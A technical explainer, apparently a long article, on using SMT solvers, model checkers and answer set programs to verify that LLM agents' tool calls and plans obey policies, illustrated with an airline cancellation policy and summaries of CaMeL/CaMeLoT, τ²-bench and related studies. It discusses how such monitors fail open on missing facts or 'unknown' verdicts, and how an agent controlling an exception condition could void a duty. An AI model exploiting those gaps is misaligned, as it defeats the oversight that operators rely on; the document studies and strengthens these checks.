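(check-sat)                ; sat
(get-value (cabin))        ; ((cabin economy))
```

Both answers are "sat", so the call could comply with the norms or break one. The verdict depends on the cabin, whose value appears in the last line, so the agent should look up the cabin before it tries to cancel.

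Dropping the asserted norms is essential. If N2 stayed in the input as an assertion, the solver would consider only situations in which N2 holds, so it would never find a violation. The checker would take the resulting "unsat" as proof of compliance and approve the cancellation of booking A.

Asking both questions sorts calls into four groups. AWS's service tests statements rather than tool calls, but it sorts them in the same way and has a name for each group:

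| Can the call comply? | Can it break a norm? | AWS's name | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | valid | run the tool |
| no | yes | invalid | block the call |
| yes | yes | satisfiable | find the missing fact |
| no | no | impossible | repair the input |

For a "satisfiable" result, the AWS service returns one scenario in which the statement is true and another in which it is false. AWS recommends comparing the two to identify the missing condition, then asking the user about it. For the booking whose cabin is unknown, the two scenarios would have different cabins. An "impossible" result means the premises contradict each other or the rules do, and contradictory rules need a different fix from a missing fact.

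The difference between checking whether a call can comply and checking whether it must comply grows as a norm gains exceptions. The full airline policy has four grounds for cancelling, while N2 has two. Under the "can comply" check, a call is blocked only if all four grounds are ruled out. If the extraction omits the customer's insurance, the solver can still satisfy the policy by treating the customer as insured and ill. The "must comply" check allows the call only if at least one of the four grounds is established.

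The stricter question also works with the faulty one-way cancellation rule described earlier, which left the solver free to set "allowed" to true for booking A. If the framework had required a proof that cancellation was allowed, it would have blocked the cancellation of booking A, because nothing in the rule implies permission to cancel a 30-hour-old economy booking. It would still have let a customer cancel a ten-hour-old booking.

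He and colleagues use the stricter question when they verify whole plans. For each tool call, their verifier must prove that the current state, together with any condition the plan has already tested, implies the tool's precondition.

A checker that requires proof blocks some calls that would have been fine, and the agent has to ask the customer for facts that no tool can look up. The short delay is usually worth it for an irreversible action such as a cancellation. A flight search does so little harm that a looser check, or none, is enough.

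A designer also has to decide what happens when the solver returns "unknown", a third answer that the standard allows when a search ends without a result. According to the cvc5 documentation, two common reasons are that the solver hit a resource limit or that its method cannot always decide problems of that class, such as formulas with "for all". N1 and N2 are too simple for this to be a worry. A norm about every passenger on a booking might use "for all", although a designer can avoid it by listing the passengers one by one.

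The danger is careless code around the solver, since a program that blocks a call only on "unsat" will let the call through on "unknown". Reddy and colleagues deliberately made a similar choice in their hand-coded checks, which allow the original call if the check crashes, so that bugs in the checks do not block legitimate work. That is reasonable in a research test, but an airline would probably prefer to block the call and hand the customer to a person.

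### Results on the airline tasks

Winston and colleagues tested their framework on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. The agent, GPT-4.1, attempted each of the 50 tasks four times, and the checker used GPT-4o as its language model.

About half of the agent's write calls (calls that change the database) were invalid without the solver, compared with 29% with it. The number of correct writes also fell with the solver, and the success rate on single attempts changed little.

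The change in consistency was larger. Success usually falls as a test demands more consecutive successes on the same task. It fell by 40% without the solver and by 26% with it. An airline would want the smaller fall because customers with the same request should get the same treatment. However, the size of the fall doesn't measure how often an agent succeeds, since an agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest would show no fall.

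Because fewer writes were correct, the headline figure of 29% invalid writes is a share of a smaller total and is harder to interpret without the count of correct writes. In a hypothetical example, an agent without a checker makes 100 writes, 50 of them invalid. If the checker leaves 45 correct writes and 18 invalid ones, 29% of writes are invalid. If it leaves 25 correct and 10 invalid, the share is still 29%, but half of the correct writes have been lost.

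The mix of tasks may partly explain why success barely moved when so many bad writes disappeared. Kang and colleagues sort the 50 airline tasks into 24 that require the agent to refuse and 26 that require it to change something. Blocking a forbidden write can be enough to rescue an attempt at a refusal task, but on a change task the agent still has to find the right write after a block, and a mistaken block may turn a success into a failure. Gains on refusal tasks and losses on change tasks could roughly cancel out. Some agents may also have given up after a rejection when a legal alternative existed. Both explanations are inferences from the totals.

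Results from Reddy and colleagues suggest that a checker need not block correct writes in this way, at least on cancellations. Their checks are short Python functions that read the booking database directly, without a solver or a second language model. The cancellation check, which covers the originals of N1 and N2, rejected 161 calls by gpt-4o-mini, all correctly. With all four checks, the model's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The two studies used different agents, so they do not show which checker is better, but reading facts directly from the database seems to avoid false alarms.

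### Why invalid writes remained

Although the solver checks every write, 29% of them are still invalid. Z3 is probably not the cause. It checks only the formulas and values it receives, and a bad write can be consistent with those in several ways.

Some of the 29% may not be policy violations. Winston and colleagues do not define "invalid", but their figure caption describes precision and recall against the writes that each task expects. If "invalid" means that a write is not one of those expected, then booking the 9:00 flight for a customer who wanted the 11:00 is an invalid write, even though no norm forbids it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* explicitly uses such a measure, calling a write "wrongful" if its tool name and arguments do not match one of the task's expected writes. A policy checker can lower an error rate measured this way but cannot bring it to zero.

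The expected writes are open to dispute. The τ³-bench revision changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks. According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), seven of those had no uniquely correct answer under the policy. Two of the seven depend on the same clause, but one revised task permits a workaround that the other refuses. An agent that follows a reasonable reading of the policy can therefore make a write that counts as invalid.

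Other invalid writes probably did break the policy. The design of the framework leaves three openings, and the paper documents the features that create them:

- The framework asks whether a call can comply, so a missing fact can turn a rejection into an approval.
- A language model supplies the facts, so a misread date or cabin goes to the solver as if it were true.
- People and language models wrote the formulas, and at least one version of the cancellation rule was too weak to forbid anything.

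The published totals do not divide the remaining invalid writes among these causes, so any ranking is a guess. Work on other checkers gives some reason to suspect the formulas. Yu and colleagues scored their solver-free system with a separate, hand-written set of rules. On the airline tasks, three of the 116 writes the system let through broke a rule, all under one clause on baggage charges. On the retail tasks, it let through 40 violations, 21 of them under two clauses that its compiled rules did not cover. The system takes no facts from the agent's claims and prefers rules that block when a fact is missing, so most of the remaining violations came from gaps in the rules. While auditing their results, He and colleagues also had to correct some specifications and add others.

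Yu and colleagues' figure of 3 in 116 can't be compared with Winston and colleagues' 29%, because the first measures broken rules and the second apparently measures departures from an answer key.

Even with perfect extraction and a strict question, the solver cannot check a fact that the policy has no variable for. AWS gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to ask to hand in homework late. If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether it is genuine, the excuse can pass the check. An airline that accepts illness as an insured reason for cancelling has the same problem. The AWS service reports the parts of a text that it could not translate, and AWS recommends treating them as a warning.

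A team that keeps the solver's input for every call can find out why the check allowed each bad write. The team first fills in any missing facts from the database and reruns the check. If the verdict changes to "unsat", a missing fact was the cause. If it stays "sat", the team corrects any values that disagree with the database and reruns the check again. If the verdict changes this time, the model misread something. If the write still passes, it either breaks a norm that the formulas fail to capture or breaks no norm, and a person has to read the policy to decide which.

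## Checking a whole plan with a model checker

For some norms, checking each call as the agent makes it catches a violation too late. Suppose an agent cancels a ten-hour-old, unflown booking, as N1 and N2 allow, and then finds that it can't send a confirmation because the customer has no email address on file. A runtime monitor can then only stop the agent from finishing. A check of the whole plan could have found the branch without a confirmation before the agent cancelled the booking.

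A checker can enforce a rule about the order of actions when the agent attempts the restricted action, but checking that late wastes work. In an example from *CaMeLoT*, a security team requires approval before anyone cuts a computer off from the network. An agent handling an alert may investigate for many steps before it tries to isolate the machine. A check at that point blocks the call, but the agent has already made all the tool calls and language-model calls that led up to it.

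Branching is another reason to check the whole plan, because a few test runs could easily miss a branch that breaks a norm.

### From a Python plan to a state machine

CaMeLoT extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that protects agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will process. CaMeL uses two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The other processes untrusted text, such as emails and web pages. It has no tools, so it can return a value such as an email address but can't change the plan. Before each tool call, CaMeL runs a policy function that inspects the call's arguments and where their values came from.

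CaMeLoT adds a check after the first model has written the plan and before any tool runs:

1. Ordinary software parses the plan into a syntax tree and finds its tool calls, assignments, branches and loops. CaMeL's Python excludes arbitrary `while` loops, which makes this easier.
2. The software turns each of these into a small piece of a state machine. A tool call becomes one state. A branch becomes a state for the test, one for each outcome, and one where the outcomes rejoin.
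3. It labels the states with the tool the plan calls there, the tools it has already called, and the origin of each argument.
4. The model checker nuXmv tests the machine against formulas in CTL.

The origin labels have four levels, from most to least trusted: text written into the plan, values from the user, the output of outside tools, and the output of the second language model. A value computed from several others takes the least trusted level among them. In CaMeLoT, a value is "tainted" if it falls in the bottom two levels. The formula AG (call_send_money → ¬recipient_tainted) rules out any plan that could send money to an account number taken from an email.

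Some agents follow a workflow that developers have fixed in advance, so there is a graph to check. *Agentproof* (2026) extracts such graphs from four popular agent frameworks. Of 18 workflows, five had structural defects such as dead ends, and ten lacked a human approval step that the policy required. The checks took less than a second even on graphs of 5,000 nodes.

Model checking can also help train a language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023) built automata from a language model's answers, tested them with NuSMV (the model checker that nuXmv extends), and used the percentage of specifications they satisfied as feedback.

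### A faulty cancellation plan

Here is a plan that an agent might write before it knows anything about the booking:

```
booking = get_booking(booking_id)
if booking.age_hours <= 24 or booking.cabin == "business":
    cancel_booking(booking_id)
else:
    explain_refusal(booking_id)
```

The plan follows N2, but it never checks whether anyone has flown and never sends a confirmation. Running it on booking A would not reveal either fault, because the plan correctly does not cancel A.

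To model a program, one labels each point in it and adds a variable for the current label, as Magnago (2020), in *nuXmv model checking*, does for a small arithmetic routine. The variable is usually called `pc`, for "program counter". A hand-written model of the cancellation plan could look like this:

```
MODULE main
VAR
  pc    : {look_up, test, cancel, refuse, confirm, done};
  flown : boolean;
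ASSIGN
  init(pc) := look_up;
  next(pc) := case
    pc = look_up : test;
    pc = test    : {cancel, refuse};
    TRUE         : done;
  esac;
  next(flown) := flown;

-- N1
CTLSPEC AG !(pc = cancel & flown);
-- N3
CTLSPEC AG (pc = cancel -> A[!(pc = done) U pc = confirm]);
```

The curly braces after `test` mean the next state can be either of the two states inside them. The model gives `flown` no starting value, so the checker tries both values, and the last assignment keeps the value fixed during a run. The model includes a `confirm` state, but no move leads there because the plan never sends a confirmation. Once a run reaches `done`, it stays there, since CTL describes infinite runs.

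Six values of `pc` and two of `flown` make at most twelve states, so nuXmv can examine them all. Both formulas are false. In shortened form, the counterexamples are:

```
N1:  look_up → test → cancel            (flown = TRUE)
N3:  look_up → test → cancel → done → done → ...
```

In the first run, the plan cancels a booking that someone has already started to use. In the second, it cancels and finishes without a confirmation. A repaired plan would test `flown` before anything else and send a confirmation after cancelling. In the model, the moves become:

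```
    pc = look_up      : test;
    pc = test & flown : refuse;
    pc = test         : {cancel, refuse};
    pc = cancel       : confirm;
    TRUE              : done;
```

nuXmv uses the first line that applies, so a flown booking always leads to a refusal. Both formulas are now true of every run.

### Conditions that the model drops

The hand-written model keeps the test of `flown` but replaces the test of age and cabin with a free choice. If someone added those two facts to the model, along with a formula for N2, the check would fail, because the model contains a run in which the plan cancels a 30-hour-old economy booking. The real plan can't do that, so the counterexample is a false alarm caused by leaving out the branch condition.

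Simplifying a model in this way is called abstraction. The simplified model contains every run of the real plan and some impossible ones. A norm that holds on every run of the simplified model therefore holds on every real run, but a run that breaks the norm may be one of the impossible ones.

Restoring the relevant detail to the model fixes this. One true-or-false variable for "at most 24 hours old or business class" is enough here, so the model doesn't need a separate state for every possible age. However, each extra variable can double the number of states, and no one has yet shown that model checking works on agent plans with hundreds of actions.

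CaMeLoT drops the conditions on all branches and loops and stores no values such as `flown`. It can't check N1 as written above, but it can check a related rule about order. If the airline had a separate tool for checking whether anyone has flown, the rule would be

AG (call_cancel → flown_check_called)

This rule rejects the faulty plan, which never calls the tool. It also accepts a plan that calls the tool but cancels even when the result shows that the passenger has flown. The corresponding rule from He and colleagues also requires that the check covered the same booking and found no flown flights. Their verifier keeps the conditions on branches.

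One of CaMeLoT's security rules suggests a different formula, A[¬call_cancel U flown_check_called]. It is not equivalent, because "until" requires the flown check to happen eventually. A plan that refuses to cancel booking A because of its age, without checking whether anyone has flown, would violate this formula although it breaks no norm.

### Loops and liveness

Loops need a similar simplification, since a model with a separate state for every possible iteration could be infinite. CaMeLoT represents a loop as an entry, a body and an exit, with a nondeterministic choice between another iteration and leaving. This keeps the model finite however often the real loop runs.

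Suppose a plan cancels a booking and then sends the confirmation twice, in a loop:

```
cancel_booking(booking_id)
for channel in ["email", "text message"]:
    send_confirmation(booking_id, channel)
```

The real loop always runs twice, but the model also contains a run that leaves the loop immediately. No confirmation goes out in that run, so N3 fails and the checker rejects the plan even though it is safe. A loop that cancels several bookings and confirms each cancellation before moving to the next booking would pass, because every run that enters the body both cancels and confirms.

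The model also contains a run that never leaves the loop. This run is harmless for a safety property such as N1, provided that nothing forbidden happens inside the loop, but it violates a liveness property that requires something to happen after the loop. The termination rule AF done, which CaMeLoT lists among its standard patterns, fails for any plan with such a loop unless the checker ignores the endless run.

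Model checkers can handle this with a fairness constraint, which limits the check to runs on which a given formula is true infinitely often, as Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues explain in *NuSMV 2.7 Tutorial*. Magnago gives the example of a counter with a reset button. The property "the counter eventually reaches 1" is false because someone could hold the button down forever, but it becomes true once a constraint excludes such runs. Choosing a better model may not remove the need for fairness conditions. *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2008) notes that, because of liveness properties, a well-known method of building finite models is incomplete without them.

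For the airline, adding `JUSTICE pc = done` would limit the check to runs that finish. The checker could then prove that the customer hears back after the loop, but it could no longer test whether the plan finishes, because that would be assumed. The assumption is reasonable for a loop over a short list if every tool call returns, but not for an agent that keeps retrying until a payment succeeds.

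The impossible runs cause the opposite mistake with properties that use E, "on some path". For example, AG EF handover requires that a handover to a human always remains possible. If the plan hands over only under a condition that never holds, no customer will reach a human. But a model that omits the condition contains a run that reaches one, so the check passes. If the check fails, the language model would get no counterexample to work from, because, as Magnago warns, a single run can't show that something is impossible.

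Engineers often deal with false alarms by refining the model automatically. Software tests whether a counterexample could occur in the real program and, if not, adds just enough detail to the model to exclude it. CaMeLoT is inspired by this method but changes the plan instead of the model, so after a false alarm the language model rewrites a plan that had nothing wrong with it. CaMeLoT argues that this usually adds one round of repair, which is better than running a bad plan halfway.

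### Results from CaMeLoT

CaMeLoT first measured how much of CaMeL's runtime checking could be done in advance, using AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection with tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. CaMeL has 28 policies for the AgentDojo tools that change something, and CaMeLoT could fully express the security part of 22. These included all of the banking and travel policies but only three of the seven for Slack. The six it could not fully express depend on facts that are unknown until the plan runs. At runtime, CaMeL still checks most rules about who may see a piece of data, because the list of people with access to a file can change.

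They then ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the plans:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both allowed the plan, and it did the task | 42 |
| Both allowed the plan, but it did not do the task | 22 |
| Both blocked the plan | 17 |
| Only CaMeL blocked the plan | 9 |
| Only CaMeLoT blocked the plan | 7 |

CaMeL and CaMeLoT agreed on 59 of the 75 plans that remained after excluding the 22 that failed at the task. CaMeL alone blocked nine plans, mostly because of facts available at runtime, such as who can access a file. The seven plans that only CaMeLoT blocked are probably false alarms about the origin of data. CaMeLoT treats a value as tainted when it can't determine in advance whether the value is trustworthy. Six of the seven plans were for office tasks, and CaMeLoT could only partly reproduce CaMeL's labels for 13 of the 14 office tools that supply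 data.

None of these runs included an attack, yet CaMeLoT blocked 24 of the 97 tasks and CaMeL blocked 26. Most of these blocks come from policies shared by both systems, so they reflect the strictness of those policies more than the effect of model checking.

A second experiment tested norms that CaMeL's checks on single calls can't express. It used seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts. One has the same form as N3: if the agent opens a ticket, it must later resolve or escalate it. The test plans were a safe plan of eight calls and seven unsafe versions of it, each breaking one rule. CaMeLoT accepted the safe plan and rejected all seven unsafe ones. A simplified version of CaMeL caught only one, which passed a tainted network address to a blocking tool. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans from prompts designed to produce bad ones, CaMeLoT caught four out of four and CaMeL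 caught none.

The developers chose these rules because CaMeL can't express them, so the comparison shows what temporal logic adds but doesn't estimate how many real violations it would catch. The safe plan also has no branches or loops, so it avoids the problems with abstraction. One of the rules requires the agent to isolate the computer eventually on every path, so it would reject a sensible branching plan that isolates the computer if the alert is genuine and closes the case if it isn't.

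The third experiment addressed the problem that a plan that does nothing can satisfy every norm. CaMeLoT can also extract requirements from the user's request and check that the plan meets them. The language model fills in one of ten templates, such as "*b* only after *a*" or "*a* requires *b* eventually", and ordinary code checks the tool names and produces the CTL formula. In one example, the user asks the agent to look through recent transactions and change the password if any are suspicious. The formula requires that changing the password remains possible after the agent has fetched the transactions.

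Claude Haiku 4.5 identified exactly the right set of state-changing tools for 85 of the 97 tasks. Crediting actions it correctly treated as conditional raises the total to 88, or 91%. For the other nine, the checker would test the plan against the wrong requirements. The score also covers only which tools a task needs, not their order or arguments.

Without the templates, the results depended heavily on the model. A formula counted as usable if it was well formed and used existing names, even if its meaning was wrong. When GPT-4.1 nano wrote CTL directly, it produced a full set of usable formulas for only 12 of the 97 tasks, and most of its failures came from invented names. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model tested with the templates, succeeded on 96 tasks without them and all 97 with them. In a smaller test of meaning, with 20 hand-picked cases, every extracted formula matched a handwritten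 one, accepted a correct plan and rejected a faulty one.

### When a language model writes the formal plan

CaMeLoT's plans are already programs, so ordinary software can translate them. Many agents plan in English, and their plans need a language model to translate them. Ramani and colleagues tested translation by a language model on PlanBench, a benchmark where each problem describes a situation, the permitted actions, a goal and a plan. The task is to decide whether the plan is valid.

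Given one worked example, the language model wrote a NuSMV model of the plan and an LTL formula requiring the plan to reach the goal eventually. The NuSMV model has a true-or-false variable for each fact and a `stage` variable that steps through the plan. An action changes the facts only if its preconditions hold. NuSMV then checked whether the model satisfied the formula. For comparison, the researchers asked the same language models to judge the plans directly.

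| Method | Unusable output | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 6.9% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 93.3% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5 directly | 0% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 34.6% | 52.1% | 59.2% | 45.5% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4o directly | 0% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 68.0% | 80.0% |

Precision is the share of accepted plans that were valid, recall is the share of valid plans that the method accepted, and F1 combines the two. With NuSMV, GPT-5 rarely accepted an invalid plan but rejected about one valid plan in fifteen. These figures exclude unusable output, and counting it as wrong would reduce GPT-5's accuracy with NuSMV to about 89%. Using NuSMV took three times as long as asking GPT-5 directly.

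Both language models are old now, and newer ones would probably make fewer translation errors. A wrong formal model can still give the right verdict, especially when there are only two possible verdicts, so the high F1 doesn't mean that 96% of the formal models were faithful to the plans. Some of the formal models that passed did not fully reflect the plan, and Dantas and colleagues point out that the study did not verify what the generated models mean. They cite a related test in which GPT-4o's translations of planning problems into a formal language were well formed 96% of the time but had the right meaning only 25% of the time.

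This weakens the guarantee because the proof is about the translation, but the agent carries out the original. Suppose an English plan for the airline omits the confirmation. A language model given N3 might add a `confirm` state when translating it, because any sensible plan would have one. NuSMV would correctly prove that the translated plan satisfies N3, but the agent would follow the English plan and send no confirmation.

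If one language model writes both the plan and the property, it may misread the goal and make the same mistake in both, so the two will agree. A badly written formal model can also pass because it has no complete runs. Cavada and colleagues warn that a contradiction in the description can leave a state with no successor, which makes some properties vacuously true. Checking that the formal model can reach its end, with a formula such as EF pc = done, would catch some of these cases.

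Software like CaMeLoT's translator can also have bugs, but it always translates the same plan in the same way, so engineers can test it and fix each bug once. A language model could make a mistake each time it translates a new plan.

Another option is to have people review the translation. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) presents a planning assistant for everyday tasks such as scheduling a week or cooking for a dinner party. GPT-4 uses templates to turn the user's wishes into LTL rules, then translates them back into English for the user to confirm. The user can also set how strictly each rule applies. GPT-4 also translates its own plan for the model checker PRISM, but users review only the translation of the rules.

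Twelve people tried the full system and three reduced versions. They rated the full system significantly higher than GPT-4 alone for performance, usefulness and satisfaction, but not for ease of use. Without the step for reviewing rules, five of the twelve gave up after at most two attempts because the system got their rules wrong and they couldn't correct the errors. The ratings are people's opinions of the plans, and the study did not separately score whether the plans were right.

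Confirming a rule in English doesn't guarantee that the formula is right either, because a user who sees only the English can't spot an error in the formula. One of VeriPlan's templates expresses "don't cook the meatballs until the ingredients are mixed" as G (¬brown U mix). The G applies the condition at every step, including those after the mixing is over. Unless `mix` stays true after that point, the formula fails as soon as the meatballs go into the pan, so it rejects the correct recipe.

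## Handling exceptions and penalties with logic programs

Policies gain exceptions over time, often in separate documents, and people sometimes have good reason to break a rule. Answer set programming suits both problems because it can express rules that hold by default unless an exception applies, and its solvers can rank plans that each break at least one rule.

### An exception to N2

Suppose the airline announces that customers may also cancel if it has changed the schedule of their flight. Here is N2 with the new exception, followed by the facts about booking A:

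```
forbidden(B) :- booking(B), not eligible(B), not excepted(B).
eligible(B)  :- age(B,H), H <= 24.
eligible(B)  :- cabin(B,business).
excepted(B)  :- schedule_changed(B).

booking(a).  age(a,30).  cabin(a,economy).
```

The program can derive neither `eligible(a)` nor `excepted(a)`, so by default it concludes `forbidden(a)`. If the airline then moves the flight, one more fact enters the program:

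```
schedule_changed(a).
```

The solver now derives `excepted(a)` and no longer derives `forbidden(a)`. N1 still applies, but nobody has flown any part of the trip, so the agent may cancel.

*Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) gives the standard definition behind this change of verdict. To test whether a set of conclusions is an answer set, one deletes every rule with a "not" condition that the set contradicts, then removes the "not" conditions from the rest. The set is an answer set if it satisfies the resulting rules and no smaller subset does. Before the schedule change, both "not" conditions hold for booking A, so the first rule becomes "forbidden if it is a booking" and yields `forbidden(a)`. After the change, the set contains `excepted(a)`, so the test deletes the first rule for booking A, and no remaining rule supports `forbidden(a)`.

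In the SMT version, someone would have to add a third alternative to the "or" in N2. That is easy for one short formula but harder when a later document changes a rule that several others depend on. In that case, it helps to be able to add an exception as a new line.

Exceptions can have exceptions too. If small schedule changes do not count, the fourth rule becomes

```
excepted(B) :- schedule_changed(B), not minor_change(B).
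```

This line is risky. If nobody recorded the size of the change, the program cannot derive that it was minor, so it lets the customer cancel. Such gaps are common enough that *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies violations that an agent cannot reliably detect because the relevant facts never appear in its context.

Answer set programming has a second kind of negation for this purpose. Unlike `not flown(B)`, `-flown(B)` holds only if the program can establish that nobody has flown. A cautious version of N1 uses both:

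```
forbidden(B) :- booking(B), not -flown(B).
```

This is N1 as a precondition, so a missing flight status blocks the cancellation.

### Duties as constraints on permitted worlds

The program above derives a verdict about one action. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) instead treats each answer set as a possible world and each norm as a constraint, which is a rule with nothing to the left of `:-`. The solver discards any world in which the right side of a constraint is true. "p is obligatory" becomes `:- not p`, which discards worlds where p does not follow from the other rules. "p is forbidden" becomes `:- not -p`, which discards worlds where p is not definitely false.

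N3, without its timing, becomes

```
:- cancelled(B), not confirmed(B).
```

The constraint rejects plans that lack a confirmation, but it never makes `confirmed(B)` true. A duty should work this way, because having a duty to send an email doesn't mean the email has been sent.

Gupta and colleagues' translation works less well for permission. They translate "p is permitted" as `:- -p`, which discards worlds where p is definitely false. Translating a permission to cancel this way would rule out a plan that explicitly records that the agent did not cancel, even though a customer with a right to cancel may also keep the booking.

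A duty that someone has already broken would leave no permitted world at all, so the encoding lets a stated condition switch a duty off. For N3, the condition could be a failure of the mail tool:

```
:- cancelled(B), not confirmed(B), not mail_failed(B).
```

Gupta and colleagues use this device on a puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Jones ought to go and help his neighbors. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. Standard deontic logic derives both a duty to tell them and a duty not to. In the answer set version, Jones staying at home cancels the duty to tell them, and the only remaining world is the sensible one in which he stays at home and does not tell them he is coming.

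The device is dangerous if the agent controls the condition. When Gupta and colleagues allow "Jones goes" to be either true or false, the program accepts two worlds, one where he goes and tells the neighbors and one where he does neither, so the duty to go has no effect. In the airline example, `mail_failed` should come from the mail tool's log and never from the agent's own account of events.

### Missing and contradictory evidence

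Ordinary answer set programs also handle contradictory records poorly. If one log records that a confirmation was sent and another records that it was not, the program contains both `confirmed(a)` and `-confirmed(a)`. It then has no answer set, so it returns no verdict on any booking.

Yang, Wu and Ji (2026), in *A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning*, store evidence for and against each fact separately. Each fact then has one of four values: supported, opposed, both or neither. The table compares this with an ordinary program that uses a violation flag, for an agent that has cancelled a booking and so has a duty under N3:

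| Evidence that the confirmation went out | Ordinary program | Four-valued verdict |
|---|---|---|
| For | no violation | compliant |
| Against | violation | noncompliant |
| None | violation | undetermined |
| Both | no answer set | noncompliant and conflicted |

The third row is the most useful in practice, because an agent should check the log when the result is "undetermined" and send the email when it is "noncompliant".

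When a norm has exceptions, a system can return several verdicts at once. Suppose the agent plans to cancel booking A and has no evidence about a schedule change. By the paper's definitions, the verdict is both "noncompliant" and "undetermined", because the plan breaks N2 on present evidence but a missing fact could excuse it. If the evidence about the schedule is contradictory, the evidence for a change is enough to trigger the exception. N2 then no longer applies, and the only verdict is "conflicted". Software that blocked only "noncompliant" plans would go ahead with the cancellation, so it should require a "compliant" verdict instead.

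Yang and colleagues also handle breaches differently from Gupta and colleagues. When a breach triggers a follow-up duty, such as apologizing for a late confirmation, Yang and colleagues keep the original violation in the report. An airline auditing its agents would want that record.

When the evidence is fixed, computing the verdict takes polynomial time. Deciding whether the plan would comply however the missing facts turned out (the "must comply" question from the section on SMT solvers) is harder. Yang and colleagues prove that this problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

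### Choosing among violations

All of these systems can report violations, but none ranks them. In *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language eFLINT*, van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2025) argue that software cannot prevent every violation by design, because people interpret the same norm differently, norms can conflict, and some duties require actions that no system can force a user to take. They conclude that systems should let violations happen, observe them, and respond with penalties or compensation.

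In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, Tummala and Inclezan (2025) apply penalties during planning. A policy author writes each rule as a permission, a prohibition or an obligation, and marks it as either strict or a default that holds "normally". The author can also specify which defaults override others. Each prohibition and obligation gets a penalty, usually of one to three points. A translator converts the policy into an answer set program, which determines which rules apply at each step of a candidate plan. The program adds penalty points when the plan includes a forbidden action or omits a required one, unless an exception has defeated the rule.

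The solver, Clingo, then searches for the best plan using soft constraints, written `:~`. An airline version could look like this:

```
:~ cancelled(B), not confirmed(B). [1@2, B]
:~ minutes(M).                     [M@1]
```

The first line adds one penalty point for each unconfirmed cancellation, and the second adds one point for each minute the plan takes. The number after `@` is a priority level. Clingo minimizes the total at level 2 and uses level 1 only to break ties. In Tummala and Inclezan's non-emergency mode, penalties have higher priority than time, and emergency mode reverses that order.

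In one example, a self-driving car must cross a small town. In non-emergency mode, it takes a route of 67 time units, stops for a school bus and incurs no penalty. In emergency mode, it crosses in 30 time units but incurs 15 penalty points: three for entering a closed road and twelve for speeding on all four stretches.

Because of the priorities, the car never weighs time against penalties. In emergency mode, it chooses the faster plan no matter how many penalty points that plan incurs. Tummala and Inclezan therefore give rules that protect people a much higher penalty, such as 50 points, and add a hard constraint that rejects every plan incurring it. They also describe a mode that minimizes penalties within a time limit, which seems closer to how a careful driver would handle an emergency.

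They tested the framework in two simulated domains against an earlier one by Harders and Inclezan, whose "risky" mode ignored the policy and took the plan with the fewest steps. The Rooms domain has nine rooms with locked doors, fires and contamination. The Traffic Norms domain is the small town, with 14 locations and 11 policy rules. Typical planning times, in seconds, were:

| Scenarios | Earlier framework | With penalties | With penalties, after optimization |
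|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms (14) | 2.3–3.4 | under 0.5 | not reported |
| Traffic, six speeds (10) | 0.6–1.8 | 3.6–5.5 | 2.6–3.4 |
| Traffic, eleven speeds (3) | 0.6–1.2 | 12.6–18.6 | 4.5–6.0 |

In the Rooms domain, both frameworks found plans of the same length. In the traffic domain, the new framework was slower because it also had to choose a good speed for each road. Tummala and Inclezan report that its plans were better, but they support this with examples and give no overall score.

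The main example is an emergency in which pedestrians are crossing the road. The older planner drives through the crossing. The new one stops, but it approaches at 85 mph on a road with a 25 mph limit. The hard constraint covers only the rules about pedestrians and school buses, so the program treats speeding towards a crossing as an ordinary offense. Such a constraint protects people only from violations of the rules that someone has listed as dangerous to break.

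### Soft constraints in an SMT solver

SMT solvers can rank violations too. In Z3, `assert-soft` adds a constraint that the solver may break at a stated cost. The following lines use the earlier declarations and the facts about booking A, but leave the solver to decide whether to cancel:

```
(assert (=> cancel (not flown)))         ; N1, hard
(assert-soft (=> cancel (or (<= age 24) (= cabin business)))
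             :weight 3)                  ; N2
(assert-soft cancel :weight 2)           ; the customer's request
(check-sat)
```

Cancelling would cost three points and refusing costs two, so Z3 refuses.

As in the earlier "can comply" check, Z3 can fill in a missing cabin as business class, and here it then selects cancellation with no penalty. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, assume the worst case instead. In their example, a car should move right for an emergency vehicle (weight 1) but must not move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2), and the car does not know whether a cyclist is there. Moving could incur a penalty of 2 and staying incurs a penalty of 1, so the car stays.

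An ordinary optimizing solver can provably find the best decision if the norms refer to what the agent believes and its beliefs are correct. The second norm then becomes "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist". N2 could likewise forbid cancellation unless the record shows a recent or business-class booking, so a missing cabin class in the record would count against the plan.

Weights are a poor way to express exceptions. Engesser and Ciabattoni suggest giving the more specific norm a higher weight so that it prevails when two norms conflict, but the general norm still counts as violated. If the airline changed the schedule of booking A, a weighted version of N2 would impose a three-point penalty for a cancellation that the policy allows. In the logic program, the exception defeats N2, so there is no violation to penalize.

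### Penalties and prices

One objection to penalties is that they let an agent break a duty whenever the benefit is large enough. In the Z3 example, raising the weight of the customer's request from two to four makes the solver cancel booking A. The weight reflects only how much the airline wants to please the customer, and the booking and the policy are unchanged. Some duties also have no natural penalty. Gupta and colleagues make this point against an older proposal to define an obligation as whatever brings a sanction when broken, since nobody is punished for failing to be kind to strangers.

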